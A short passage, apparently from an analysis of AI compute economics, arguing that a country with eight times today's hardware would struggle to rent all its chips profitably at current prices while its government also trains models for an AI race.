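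The second figure is not far from what Carpinelli and colleagues expect of today's data centres. But those data centres rent out their chips in a market where computing power is scarce. To reach that figure, a country with eight times as much hardware would have to find profitable work for all of it at close to current rental prices, while its government used many of the chips to train models for the race.
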